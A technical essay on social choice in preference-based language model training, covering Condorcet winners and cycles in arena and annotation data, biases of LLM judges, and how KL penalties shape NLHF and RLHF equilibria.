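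| Comparisons | Condorcet winner | Cycle among the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, early release | GPT-4 | Yes |
| TIGER-Lab, text to video | StableVideoDiffusion | Yes |
| TIGER-Lab, text to image | PlayGroundV2.5 | No |
| Later Arena results, text | Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| Later Arena results, images from text | An anonymized model, "A" | Yes |
| Later Arena results, questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Yes |
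| Later Arena results, web search | Perplexity's Reasoning Pro | No |

Gharat and colleagues used only some of the available models. From the three public collections, they chose a subset in which every pair of models had been compared at least once. From the later Arena results, they kept only models with public prices, because they were designing an algorithm that accounts for each model's cost. Leaving out models can create a Condorcet winner by removing the only model that beats it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, won against only four rivals.

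They don't give the number of votes behind each pair, and a minimum of one vote is very low. The early Chatbot Arena release has about 33,000 votes on 20 models, which form 190 pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 174, and a 95% interval around an even split would extend about 7 percentage points either way. The votes were uneven, so some pairs have much wider intervals.

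Chance is still unlikely to explain seven winners out of seven. If independent coin tosses decided every pair among eight models, one model would beat all the others only 6% of the time. In the Arena image comparisons, which have eight models, A gets at least 60% against every rival.

The cycles are less certain. Among the image models, B beats D, D beats C and C beats B, as in the earlier example, with majorities of only 52%, 52% and 51%. If these shares are right, the set has a winner only because it includes A. Without A, the maximal lottery would give B and C 40% each and D 20%. This fits the earlier prediction that winners are common when the options differ greatly in quality and less common when they are nearly equal.

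All seven sets also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy. Under this condition, if one model beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third by at least the larger of those two margins. In the image comparisons, A gets 63% against D, and D gets 52% against C, so A should get at least 63% against C, but it gets only 60%. A gap this small could be sampling error, so the violations don't establish that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

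### From the best model to the best response

A model can be the Condorcet winner even if no individual prompt has one. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, each give one response to every prompt, and the prompts are of two equally common kinds:

| | Prefer X to Y | Prefer Y to Z | Prefer Z to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half the prompts** | 80% | 55% | 52% |
| **The other half** | 48% | 45% | 20% |
| **All prompts together** | 64% | 50% | 36% |

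Over all prompts, X beats each of its two rivals 64% of the time, even though preferences among the three responses form a cycle on every prompt. This happens because, against each rival, X wins by a lot on some prompts and loses by a little on others, and a model-level comparison averages these margins.

The equilibrium for individual prompts would be very different from the model-level result. For the prompts in the first row, the formula for three-option cycles gives Z's response a probability of 81%, X's 14% and Y's 5%. For the other half of the prompts, the probabilities for Y and Z are swapped. The response from X, the best model, therefore has only a 14% chance of being chosen on any prompt. Always giving X's response would still be a good policy, since it never loses by more than 52% to 48%.

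Conversely, models can form a cycle even when every prompt has a response that everyone prefers. Suppose everyone ranks three models, from best to worst, X–Y–Z for mathematics, Y–Z–X for poems and Z–X–Y for travel advice. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two thirds of the votes. This is the Condorcet paradox with prompts in place of voters.

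Model-level cycles may come from such differences in strengths. On questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. Perhaps one of these models reads charts well and another describes photographs well. Different pairs of models also answered different prompts, because visitors enter their own. If a pair got more questions about charts, the model that reads charts better would have an advantage.

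We can also infer little from a model-level winner about the other responses the same model could have written. GPT-4 might produce a thousand different answers to a request for a birthday poem. A visitor to Chatbot Arena sees one of them beside one answer from another model, whereas NLHF has to compare all of them with one another.

### Cycles that researchers built

Some papers report results on "cyclic preference" data, which readers could mistake for evidence that cycles are common. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* to test a preference model that can represent cycles. They started with UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with four responses each. GPT-4, not people, rated every response on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following.

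Zhang and colleagues searched for three responses that would form a cycle if the criterion changed from one comparison to the next. The following ratings would qualify:

| | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Response A** | 3 | 3 |
| **Response B** | 2 | 5 |
| **Response C** | 4 | 4 |

Response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. But a person who cares only about honesty ranks C first, then A, then B, and one who cares only about helpfulness ranks B first, then C, then A. Neither person's preferences form a cycle, and a population of only these two types has no majority cycle either.

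The search produced four data sets of 216 to 363 examples each. These sizes can't be used to estimate how often majority cycles occur, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases that formed a cycle under this procedure. They also describe a few examples that they believe are cyclic without a change of criterion. Because these examples were chosen to illustrate such cycles, they can show that the cycles are possible but not how common they are.

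Zhang and colleagues' model predicted all the cyclic comparisons in the data correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. A model that gives each response a score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the best Bradley–Terry result was near the maximum of 67%, although Zhang and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing.

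Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, used UltraFeedback in the same way and added a second kind of example, in which a fourth response beats the three in the cycle. The researchers built every one of these examples to have a Condorcet winner. Each example has six comparisons, three that involve the winner and three that form the cycle. During training, accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, which is the accuracy expected if a model's predictions are correct for the winner's comparisons and random for the others. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle.

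Huang and colleagues also prove that the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' preference model can't represent a Condorcet winner when other responses form a cycle, which matters to anyone who uses the model to count winners. In this version, each response is an arrow in a plane, and it beats those whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The arrows of a cycle must go all the way round, so no response can have them all within that half-turn and beat every member. A prompt in this version therefore has either a complete order of responses or no Condorcet winner. Versions with more dimensions can represent a winner above a cycle, though no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle.

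The choice of preference model can therefore determine the result regardless of the data. A Bradley–Terry model gives every prompt a Condorcet winner unless scores tie. A two-dimensional model will misreport some cases in which one response beats all the others and those others form a cycle. A study that relies on a preference model should at least check that the model can represent every pattern it is meant to count.

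If preferences contain real cycles, models that allow cycles might predict them better, but results on standard benchmarks are mixed. On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' model, which allows cycles, averaged 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9% when both used a two-billion-parameter language model. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 91.9% against 90.6%. On the newer RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues found the two almost equal with the larger language model, both rounding to 70.1%, while their own hybrid reached 71.0%.

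Even the larger gains aren't evidence of cycles. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, and one pair can't form a cycle. In RewardBench 2, it mostly picks the best of four responses, and the test's designers already know which one is correct, so a winner exists by design. The more complex models may fit the training data better for other reasons.

### Cycles in an AI judge

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to compare responses. A model's choices can form a cycle, with $a$ chosen over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. This resembles the inconsistency of a single voter rather than the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

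One cause of such contradictions is that a direct comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two responses. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order of the two responses changed in 9% of cases.

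In a second experiment, the judges assessed only whether two responses followed the formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. The judges gave the two responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

A judge that reports preferences where people have none can create a Condorcet winner as well as a cycle. Suppose people are indifferent among eight equally good responses. If the judge always prefers the more assertive response, the most assertive one will appear to be the Condorcet winner. If the judge favors assertiveness in some comparisons and length in others, a cycle may appear instead.

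The order of the responses can also affect a judge's preference. Zhang and colleagues point out that preference models that read two responses in sequence often change their estimate when the order is reversed, even if their developers shuffled the order during training. The two estimates then don't add up to one, so the game between two policies is no longer symmetric. Averaging the estimates from both orders restores the symmetry, but the average may be close to one half when the judge responds mainly to position.

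These flaws affect training whenever a developer uses the judge's preferences as the payoff. NLHF would then find the equilibrium of the judge's preferences, including any cycles among them. Counting the judge's cycles would help predict how much the trained model randomizes, but it wouldn't measure how often people's majorities conflict.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

People are also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for participants who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items that one person had rated twice, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

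Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether such inconsistency affects majority decisions, using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. They divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. A lower ratio counts as more consistent.

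They drew five annotators at a time and classified a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the classification of 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points higher on average.

The 18.6% is hard to interpret because it may combine two tests. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 prompts changed when they used only the more consistent annotators and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. Together, these are 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If the 18.6% does combine both tests, removing the less consistent annotators changed 17 prompts, or about 11%.

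A small panel's verdict also depends on chance. If 60% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, the majorities of two separate panels of five will disagree about it 43% of the time. Separating the effect of inconsistency from that of sampling would require removing the same number of annotators at random and counting how many verdicts change.

Their measure may also count some annotators as inconsistent because they drew finer distinctions, not because they were careless. An annotator who gives a low score to a mild question about self-harm and a high score to a dangerous one varies more within the theme than one who rates both near 100. Removing such annotators would change whose opinions the majority represents.

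Changes in harm classifications do not translate directly into changes in comparisons. An annotator who is 13 points more lenient than average on everything may move a prompt below the cut-off of 50. When she compares two responses, her leniency applies equally to both and does not affect which one she prefers. A similar test with comparisons could therefore find fewer reversals, though it could find more if annotators are particularly unsure about close pairs.

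What the result does show is that errors in one direction are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer response $y$ to $y'$, but 30% of annotators answer at random. The observed share falls to

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 57\%.$$

Random answers leave the majority on the same side, so they don't change the Condorcet winner in a large enough sample. They do make the margin 30% smaller, so researchers need about twice as many labels to detect it.

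Suppose instead that 20% of annotators always pick the longer response without reading either. If $p$ is the share of the other annotators who prefer the longer response, it wins when $0.8p + 0.2$ exceeds one half, which happens when $p$ is above 37.5%. The longer response would therefore win even if 62% of the other annotators preferred the shorter one, and collecting more labels from the same kind of annotators would not correct the error.

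A bias of this kind can also hide cycles. If enough annotators always favour the longer response, the longest response becomes the Condorcet winner on every prompt, whatever the attentive annotators prefer. Annotators who answer at random, by contrast, leave a cycle in place. A high rate of Condorcet winners in annotation data could therefore reflect a shared bias, and researchers would need to check whether the winning responses are unusually long or confident.

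Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in widely used feedback data, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Most existing data sets therefore can't be used to tell whether a 55% to 45% split means that people disagree or that many of them have no settled opinion. This matters for NLHF because it treats both as preferences, and so may randomize between responses because of opinions that people might change the next day.

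### The missing study

A study could directly measure how often human preferences among responses have a Condorcet winner. It could start with 200 real user prompts, half factual or technical and half mainly a matter of taste, such as requests for poems, jokes and gift ideas. Each prompt would have eight responses, which would all come from one strong model for half the prompts of each kind and from eight models of very different ability for the rest.

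This would test both predictions of the view that winners are common. Each comparison, between kinds of prompt or between sources of responses, would have 100 prompts in each group. The standard error of the difference would be at most 7 percentage points, so the study could detect a difference of 20 points but not one of 5.

For each prompt, 500 people from the population the model is meant to serve would rank all eight responses. They should be able to declare ties, which would count as half a vote for each response, as in NLHF. Researchers should randomize the order of the responses and ask a concrete question, such as "Which answer would you rather have received?" Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. They would then be disagreeing about what the question means rather than about which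 response is better.

A full ranking provides judgments on all 28 pairs at once, but it prevents any individual's preferences from forming a cycle, which separate comparisons would allow. For about 20 prompts, another group should therefore judge the pairs separately, so that researchers can see whether the method changes the majorities. A tenth of the participants should rank the same responses again a week later, to show how many of the close majorities depend on unstable opinions.

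The test could count a pair as decided when one response gets at least 279 of the 500 votes, or 55.8%. If people were evenly divided, a given response would reach that number about 0.5% of the time. A prompt has a winner if one response wins a decided pair against each of its seven rivals, and no winner if every response loses at least one decided pair. All other prompts are undetermined. Any of the eight responses could be falsely named the winner, so the chance of that error is at most about 4%. The chance of wrongly reporting no winner is slightly lower, because one of the true winner's seven rivals would have to appear to beat it.

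The test would detect clear majorities reliably and narrow ones rarely:

| True share who prefer the better response | Chance that the pair is decided correctly |
|---|---|
| 52% | 5% |
| 55% | 38% |
| 57% | 72% |
| 60% | 98% |

Many prompts with eight good responses from one model would probably remain undetermined. That would still be informative, because a policy that always gave one of the leading responses would lose to the others by only a few points. The researchers should publish the undetermined share next to the shares with and without a winner. They should also compare the results with data simulated from a preference model without cycles, to check for sampling error.

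The same rankings would show how the rate changes with the number of responses, because eight responses contain 56 groups of three, 70 of four and 56 of five. If winners are much rarer among eight responses than among three, the theorems about long lists are relevant to real preferences. If the rate hardly falls, people probably share a standard of quality that the random models leave out.

Researchers should count near-copies once as separate responses and once as a single answer. Two people who hadn't seen the votes could group responses that give the same advice or name the same gift. The difference between the two counts would show how often a mixed equilibrium varies only the wording.

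The study would need 100,000 rankings, or about 13,000 hours at eight minutes each. That is expensive for a university but feasible for a large developer. A pilot with 20 prompts would take a tenth of the time and would show whether most prompts have a Condorcet winner or very few do.

Even so, eight responses are a tiny part of what a model could write. For a few prompts with a winner, researchers could draw 50 new responses from the same model and have people compare each with the winner. If none of the 50 beat it, and each comparison had enough votes to decide it, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the model's responses would beat it. Among a million possible responses, that could still be as many as about 60,000.

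## From a Condorcet winner to a model that gives one answer

When a prompt has a Condorcet winner, the unregularized NLHF equilibrium always gives that response. But developers normally train with a KL penalty, and a penalty of any strength leaves some probability on every response the reference policy can produce. How close a model comes to giving one answer depends on the strength of the penalty, the size of the winner's majorities and what counts as the same answer.

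### The equilibrium with a penalty

In the regularized game that Halpern and colleagues describe, each player's payoff is her probability of winning the comparison, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence of her policy from the reference policy. Take a single prompt, and let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy gives response $y$. Against a rival policy $\pi'$, a player chooses $\pi$ to maximize

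$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ \pi') \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi')$ is the win rate of $y$, the probability that a random person prefers it to a response drawn from $\pi'$. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$ for every response:

$$P(y \succ \pi') - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \tau = \lambda.$$

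Solving for $\pi(y)$ shows that it is proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi')/\tau}$. The game is symmetric and has only one equilibrium, so both players use the same policy there. If they used different ones, swapping them would give a second equilibrium. The equilibrium policy therefore satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}}{\sum_{z}\mu(z)\,e^{P(z \succ \pi^*)/\tau}}.$$

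The exponential is always positive, so every response with a positive reference probability still has a positive probability at equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore never deterministic for positive $\tau$, unless the reference policy already gives only one response. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$.

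As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium $\pi^*$ approaches a maximal lottery, or the one closest to the reference policy if there are several. To see why, let $q$ be any maximal lottery. Before penalties are counted, $\pi^*$ wins at most half of its comparisons with $q$. After they are counted, $\pi^*$ must do at least as well as $q$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy can be no larger than $q$'s. So if two responses tie and each beats all the others, a model trained with a very small penalty gives both, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

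### One winner among eleven responses

Suppose one response beats each of ten others by 60% to 40%, the ten tie among themselves, and the reference policy gives all eleven the same probability. Let $p$ be the winner's equilibrium probability. Its win rate is $0.5p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1p$, and the win rate of each other response is $0.4p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.1p$. The difference is 0.1 whatever $p$ is, so the winner is $e^{0.1/\tau}$ times as likely as any one rival:

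$$p = \frac{e^{0.1/\tau}}{e^{0.1/\tau}+10}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ this is about 21%, up from 9% in the reference policy. At $\tau = 0.01$ it is 99.95%.

The same calculation works when the reference probabilities are unequal. The winner's odds are then its odds under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{0.1/\tau}$:

| Winner's reference probability | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.01$ | $\tau = 0.001$ |
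|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 21% | 99.95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2% | almost 100% |

A winner with smaller majorities needs a weaker penalty to get the same probability. A winner with 51% against each rival gets the same probability at $\tau = 0.001$ as a winner with 60% gets at $\tau = 0.01$.

Published experiments include penalties across this whole range. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* trained a language model with half a billion parameters using Nash-MD-PG, an NLHF algorithm from Munos and colleagues, and tried $\tau$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The smallest worked best, and it would make the equilibrium in the example effectively deterministic. But the values were compared by how often a preference model favoured the trained model's responses over the starting model's, and a strong penalty limits that rate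 by keeping the two models similar.

The trained model may also have been far from its equilibrium. Training took 1,000 steps with batches of 32, on prompts from 11,826 dialogues. If each batch held 32 prompts, training used each prompt fewer than three times on average. The model could have sampled only a handful of responses to each, so any convergence on a winner had to come from training on other prompts.

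The same paper says that NLHF methods typically converge to mixed strategies "unless one option is overwhelmingly preferred". Without a penalty, a bare majority against each rival is enough. With one, the statement is closer to the truth, because the winner's lead has to make up for a low reference probability. In the example, the winner gets at least half the probability only if its share against each rival exceeds 50% by at least

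$$\tau \,\log\frac{1-\mu}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is its reference probability.

The reference probability $\mu$ of any specific long text is tiny. If the reference model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of one half on average, then $\mu = 2^{-500}$ for the whole text. Even at $\tau = 0.001$, that text would need about 85% support against every rival to get half of the regularized model's probability. It would need less if many of the rivals are bad, since training also makes those less likely. Still, a regularized model will rarely repeat a long answer word for word merely because that text is the Condorcet winner.

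### Winners among a few samples

Researchers usually look for a winner among a few sampled responses, whereas the equilibrium covers every response the reference model can write. Suppose people rank responses by quality in the same order, so that the better response always wins a majority. The best of four samples is then the Condorcet winner of those four. A fifth sample is equally likely to take any of the five places in the order, so on average 20% of the model's further responses would beat the best of four. About 1.5% would beat the best of 64.

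This argument assumes the conditions most favorable to having a Condorcet winner. If people's tastes conflict, a new response can also complete a cycle and leave the longer list with no winner. Adding any number of responses that lose to the current winner leaves it the winner.

A text that would beat every other text has no practical effect if the reference model would almost never produce it. Halpern and colleagues explain that NLHF trains a language model through self-play, against opponents generated from its earlier versions. A response that none of those versions produces can influence training only through similar responses. Halpern and colleagues also point out that human labels cover only a few of the possible comparisons, so the preference model has to predict the majorities for most of the texts the policy writes.

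### One text, one meaning or one stance

Whether a model gives "one answer" depends on which responses count as the same. Take the question "Should cities ban cars from their centres?":

| Level | Two responses are the same if they |
|---|---|
| **String** | match character for character |
| **Meaning** | give the same advice for the same reasons |
| **Stance** | take the same side |

A model can vary its wording while always expressing the same meaning. In the earlier example of a summary with three phrasings, the unregularized equilibrium mixes three strings with the same meaning.

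With a penalty, the number of wordings makes no difference to the total probability of a meaning. Suppose every wording of a meaning has the same win rate $W$. Adding up the equilibrium formula over those wordings gives

$$\pi^*(\text{meaning}) \propto \mu(\text{meaning})\,e^{W/\tau},$$

where $\mu(\text{meaning})$ is the total reference probability of all the wordings. The eleven responses in the example could therefore be eleven meanings with a thousand equally likely wordings each. At $\tau = 0.01$ the winning meaning would get 99.95% of the probability and each of its wordings about 0.1%. A user who asked repeatedly would get the same advice in different words.

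Small preferences about wording begin to matter when $\tau$ is small enough. If 51% of people prefer one of those thousand wordings to each of the others, that wording is 2.7 times as likely as any other at $\tau = 0.01$. At $\tau = 0.001$ it is about 22,000 times as likely and gets 96% of the probability.

Different wordings of the same answer are seldom exact copies, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates, however similar, can change a maximal lottery. The change can be large for individual strings but is usually small for meanings. If the maximal lottery over the different meanings is unique, each meaning's total probability stays close to its value in that lottery when its wordings are almost identical. This is because, as described earlier, a limit of maximal lotteries is itself maximal and exact copies don't affect the totals. The division among the wordings can still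 jump from one string to a mixture, and when two meanings are nearly tied, the totals can jump as well.

Grouping responses too broadly causes a different error. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study the features that a reward model uses to tell responses apart. In their example, three responses form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, which no score can reproduce. Features that distinguish all three responses reveal the cycle, but coarser features that treat the first and third as identical hide it.

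The merged response then ties with the second one, because one of its two members gets two thirds against the second and the other gets one third. If the stronger member got 70%, the merged response would average about 52% and look like a Condorcet winner. But its two members are not the same answer, since two thirds of people prefer the third response to the first. Anyone who groups responses before counting winners should check that people are close to indifferent within each group and that its members do about equally well against everything else.

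Dong and colleagues prove that finer features reduce the error from merging different responses but raise the lower bound on the error from cycles. In their experiments, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit. Their theorems cover reward models and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They don't cover NLHF, which can represent a cycle. The choice of features still matters for NLHF, because a preference model can't represent a majority preference between two responses with the same features.

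For minority views, the stance a response takes matters most. Liu and colleagues, who welcome mixed equilibria, worry most about prompts that "solicit opinions rather than objective facts", but their theorem concerns individual responses, not stances. If 60% of people support a car ban and each of them prefers any essay for it to any essay against it, the top cycle contains only essays in favour. The equilibrium might mix a dozen of these essays, but none would argue against the ban.

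Telling these cases apart would require measuring how much a trained model's output varies in wording, meaning and stance. Maura-Rivero and colleagues measured output probabilities in their colour experiment, but the answers were single words, so the three could not vary separately. The main comparisons in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* measure how often a preference model favours each method's responses, not how varied those responses are. A better test would draw a hundred responses per prompt before and after training and estimate how often two responses in each set match in wording, in meaning and in stance. For three equally likely wordings of one argument, those rates would be 33%, 100% and 100%.

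### What reward-based training does instead

RLHF without a penalty gives all the probability to the highest-scoring response, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues distinguish four cases, assuming no penalty and no ties:

| Majority preferences | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Bradley–Terry model | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| Have no cycle but don't follow that model | One response, possibly not the winner | The Condorcet winner |
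| Have a cycle below a Condorcet winner | One response, possibly not the winner | The Condorcet winner |
| Have no Condorcet winner | One response | A mixture |

A model that gives one answer is therefore no evidence that people's preferences have a winner, unless we know how the developer trained it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the second case with the five rankings from the earlier colour example, two red–green–blue and three blue–red–green. With these rankings, NLHF settles on blue and RLHF on red.

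RLHF's choice here depends on how often green appears in the comparisons, although nobody ranks green first. Let $d$ be the share of draws that are green when developers pick the responses to compare. Red does better than blue against green by 40 percentage points. It does worse by 10 points against each of the other two colours, counting a comparison of a colour with itself as a tie. Red's Borda score therefore exceeds blue's by

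$$0.4\,d - 0.1\,(1-d) = 0.5\,d - 0.1,$$

which is positive only if $d$ is above 20%. If green appears less often than that, RLHF chooses blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found the same effect when they trained their small model without green: RLHF switched from red to blue, while the method from the NLHF family still chose blue.

With a strong penalty, though, NLHF can also favour red. Its win rates are against its own policy, and a strong penalty keeps that policy close to the reference, so the win rates are close to Borda scores. Starting from a reference policy that gives each colour one third, the equilibrium formula gives:

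| $\tau$ | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.99% |

The threshold is again 20%. Red is the most likely colour as long as the policy itself gives green more than 20%, which happens when $\tau$ is above about 0.43. NLHF's advantage in finding the Condorcet winner therefore depends on a penalty weak enough to let training remove most of the losing responses.

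The same value of $\tau$ also has a much weaker effect in RLHF than in NLHF. In the example with eleven responses, 60% support corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, while the difference in win rates is 0.1. At $\tau = 0.1$, RLHF would give the winner a probability of 85% and NLHF only 21%. For nearly even splits, NLHF with penalty $\tau$ behaves like RLHF with a penalty of about $4\tau$. If a study trained both methods with the same $\tau$ and found more varied output from NLHF, this difference in scale might be the only reason.

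Developers can also make RLHF find the Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority before fitting the reward model. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many of their pairwise contests they win. A Condorcet winner wins all of them, so it comes first. For the five annotators, blue wins two contests and red only one, so RLHF would choose blue. This method requires enough labels on each pair to establish the majority, but many data sets have only one label per pair.

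The two methods still differ when there is no Condorcet winner. RLHF's choice in a cycle can depend entirely on which comparisons are missing from the data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a cycle in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. If the data has no comparison of $a$ and $c$, $a$ looks best. If the comparison of $a$ and $b$ is missing instead, $b$ looks best.

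### The case against a single answer

If a little over half of the evaluators prefer one of two responses, RLHF and NLHF both always give that response. If a few evaluators then change their minds, both methods switch completely to the other. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that always giving the majority's choice is biased against nearly half the population, and that switching completely is too sensitive to small changes.

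Kim and colleagues propose that a policy should satisfy population-proportional alignment. If a share $w$ of evaluators rank a response first, the policy must give it a probability of at least $\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is positive and may depend on the preference profile. With $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities equal the shares of first choices. Unregularized RLHF and NLHF fail the condition for every positive $\alpha$, because a response that 49% rank first can get probability zero. They also want to limit how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting its preferences.

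Random dictatorship, which picks a random person's favourite, satisfies both conditions perfectly, but pairwise data may not be enough to carry it out. For example, if half of the people rank three responses $a$–$b$–$c$ and the other half $c$–$b$–$a$, every pair is tied and nobody ranks $b$ first. If the halves instead rank them $b$–$a$–$c$ and $c$–$a$–$b$, every pair is still tied, but half rank $b$ first. Kim and colleagues work out which sets of first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy from those. They also offer a version that can be adjusted gradually from proportional probabilities towards the Condorcet winner.

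NLHF isn't even roughly proportional when there is a cycle. In the earlier profile of 100 voters, 48 rank $a$ first, but the maximal lottery gives it a probability of only 2%.

In this profile, the comparisons determine the first-choice shares. A response's share of first choices can't exceed its smallest share in any comparison, which is 48% for $a$, 3% for $b$ and 49% for $c$. These limits add up to 100%, as the first-choice shares must, so each share equals its limit. A proportional method could therefore give $a$ its 48% from the same data.

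For three groups with rotated rankings, the maximal lottery's probabilities match the group sizes only when all three groups are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used equal groups in their cycle experiment, so the even split between colours in their results doesn't show that NLHF represents groups fairly. When the groups differ in size, some minorities can get far more than their share and others almost nothing.

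### The case for the majority's choice

Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the model should say blue when most people prefer blue to every other colour. They regard a Condorcet winner as the option that best represents the group, and a mixture as appropriate only when majorities conflict.

If the aim is to please as many users as possible, always giving the response that the majority prefers works better than giving each response in proportion to its support. Suppose 60% of users prefer one response and 40% prefer the other. Always giving the first pleases 60% of users, while the proportional policy pleases $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ on average. However, always giving the first means the smaller group never gets its preferred response, which the proportional policy would give 40% of the time.

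A single answer can also serve minorities better than a mixture does. Suppose that, on a political question, 45% of people most prefer an essay in favour, 40% an essay against, and 15% a balanced essay, which everyone else ranks second. The balanced essay beats the essay in favour by 55% to 45% and the essay against by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner. An exactly proportional model would give the balanced essay only 15% of the time, and at least 36% of users would get the response they like least. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their condition considers only first choices. The condition's advantage is clearest when no compromise is possible, such as when a user asks for one name for a cat.

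Halpern and colleagues report a more general argument for NLHF, due to Gölz and colleagues. Suppose each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the differences in satisfaction multiplied by $\eta$. Satisfaction can't be inferred exactly from comparisons, so any method can fall short of the best possible average. For large $\eta$, the best possible average is at most about $\eta/2$ times what NLHF achieves, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$. A similar guarantee holds with a KL penalty, provided we compare NLHF's policy only with policies that are as close to the reference as it is. But the guarantee covers only worst-case average satisfaction, and the average can be high even when a minority is ignored completely.

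Those who favour variety can reply that users may ask again. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* considers three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. Under NLHF, a user has a 56% chance of seeing her favourite response within two tries and 70% within three. With a Condorcet winner, either unregularized method produces the same response on every try. But the paper also says that random answers can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical.

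### Proportional answers through the penalty

The complaint about sensitivity applies mainly to training without a penalty. With two responses and an even reference policy, a response with support $s$ gets an equilibrium probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-1/2)/\tau}}.$$

The probability changes smoothly as $s$ passes one half. At $\tau = 0.01$, 51% support gives a probability of 73%, and 60% support gives almost 100%. At $\tau = 0.25$, the result is close to proportional, with 51% support giving 51%, 60% giving 60% and 90% giving 83%. RLHF with $\tau = 1$ is exactly proportional in this case, because the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds.

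So a developer could get nearly proportional answers from either method by using a stronger penalty. One drawback is that the reference policy rarely gives all responses the same probability. If it gives a minority's response a probability of 1%, a strong penalty keeps that response rare however many people prefer it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues similarly criticize regularization for keeping the model close to a pretrained model that nobody has aligned with human preferences.

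The other drawback is that the penalty does not distinguish mistakes from opinions. If 10% of annotators prefer a wrong answer because they missed an error, the model gives that answer 17% of the time at $\tau = 0.25$. Exact proportionality has the same weakness, since a false belief held by 10% of people would appear in 10% of the answers. Proportionality is therefore much easier to justify for questions of taste and value than for questions of fact, and a developer who adopts it on those grounds would need to tell the two kinds of question apart.

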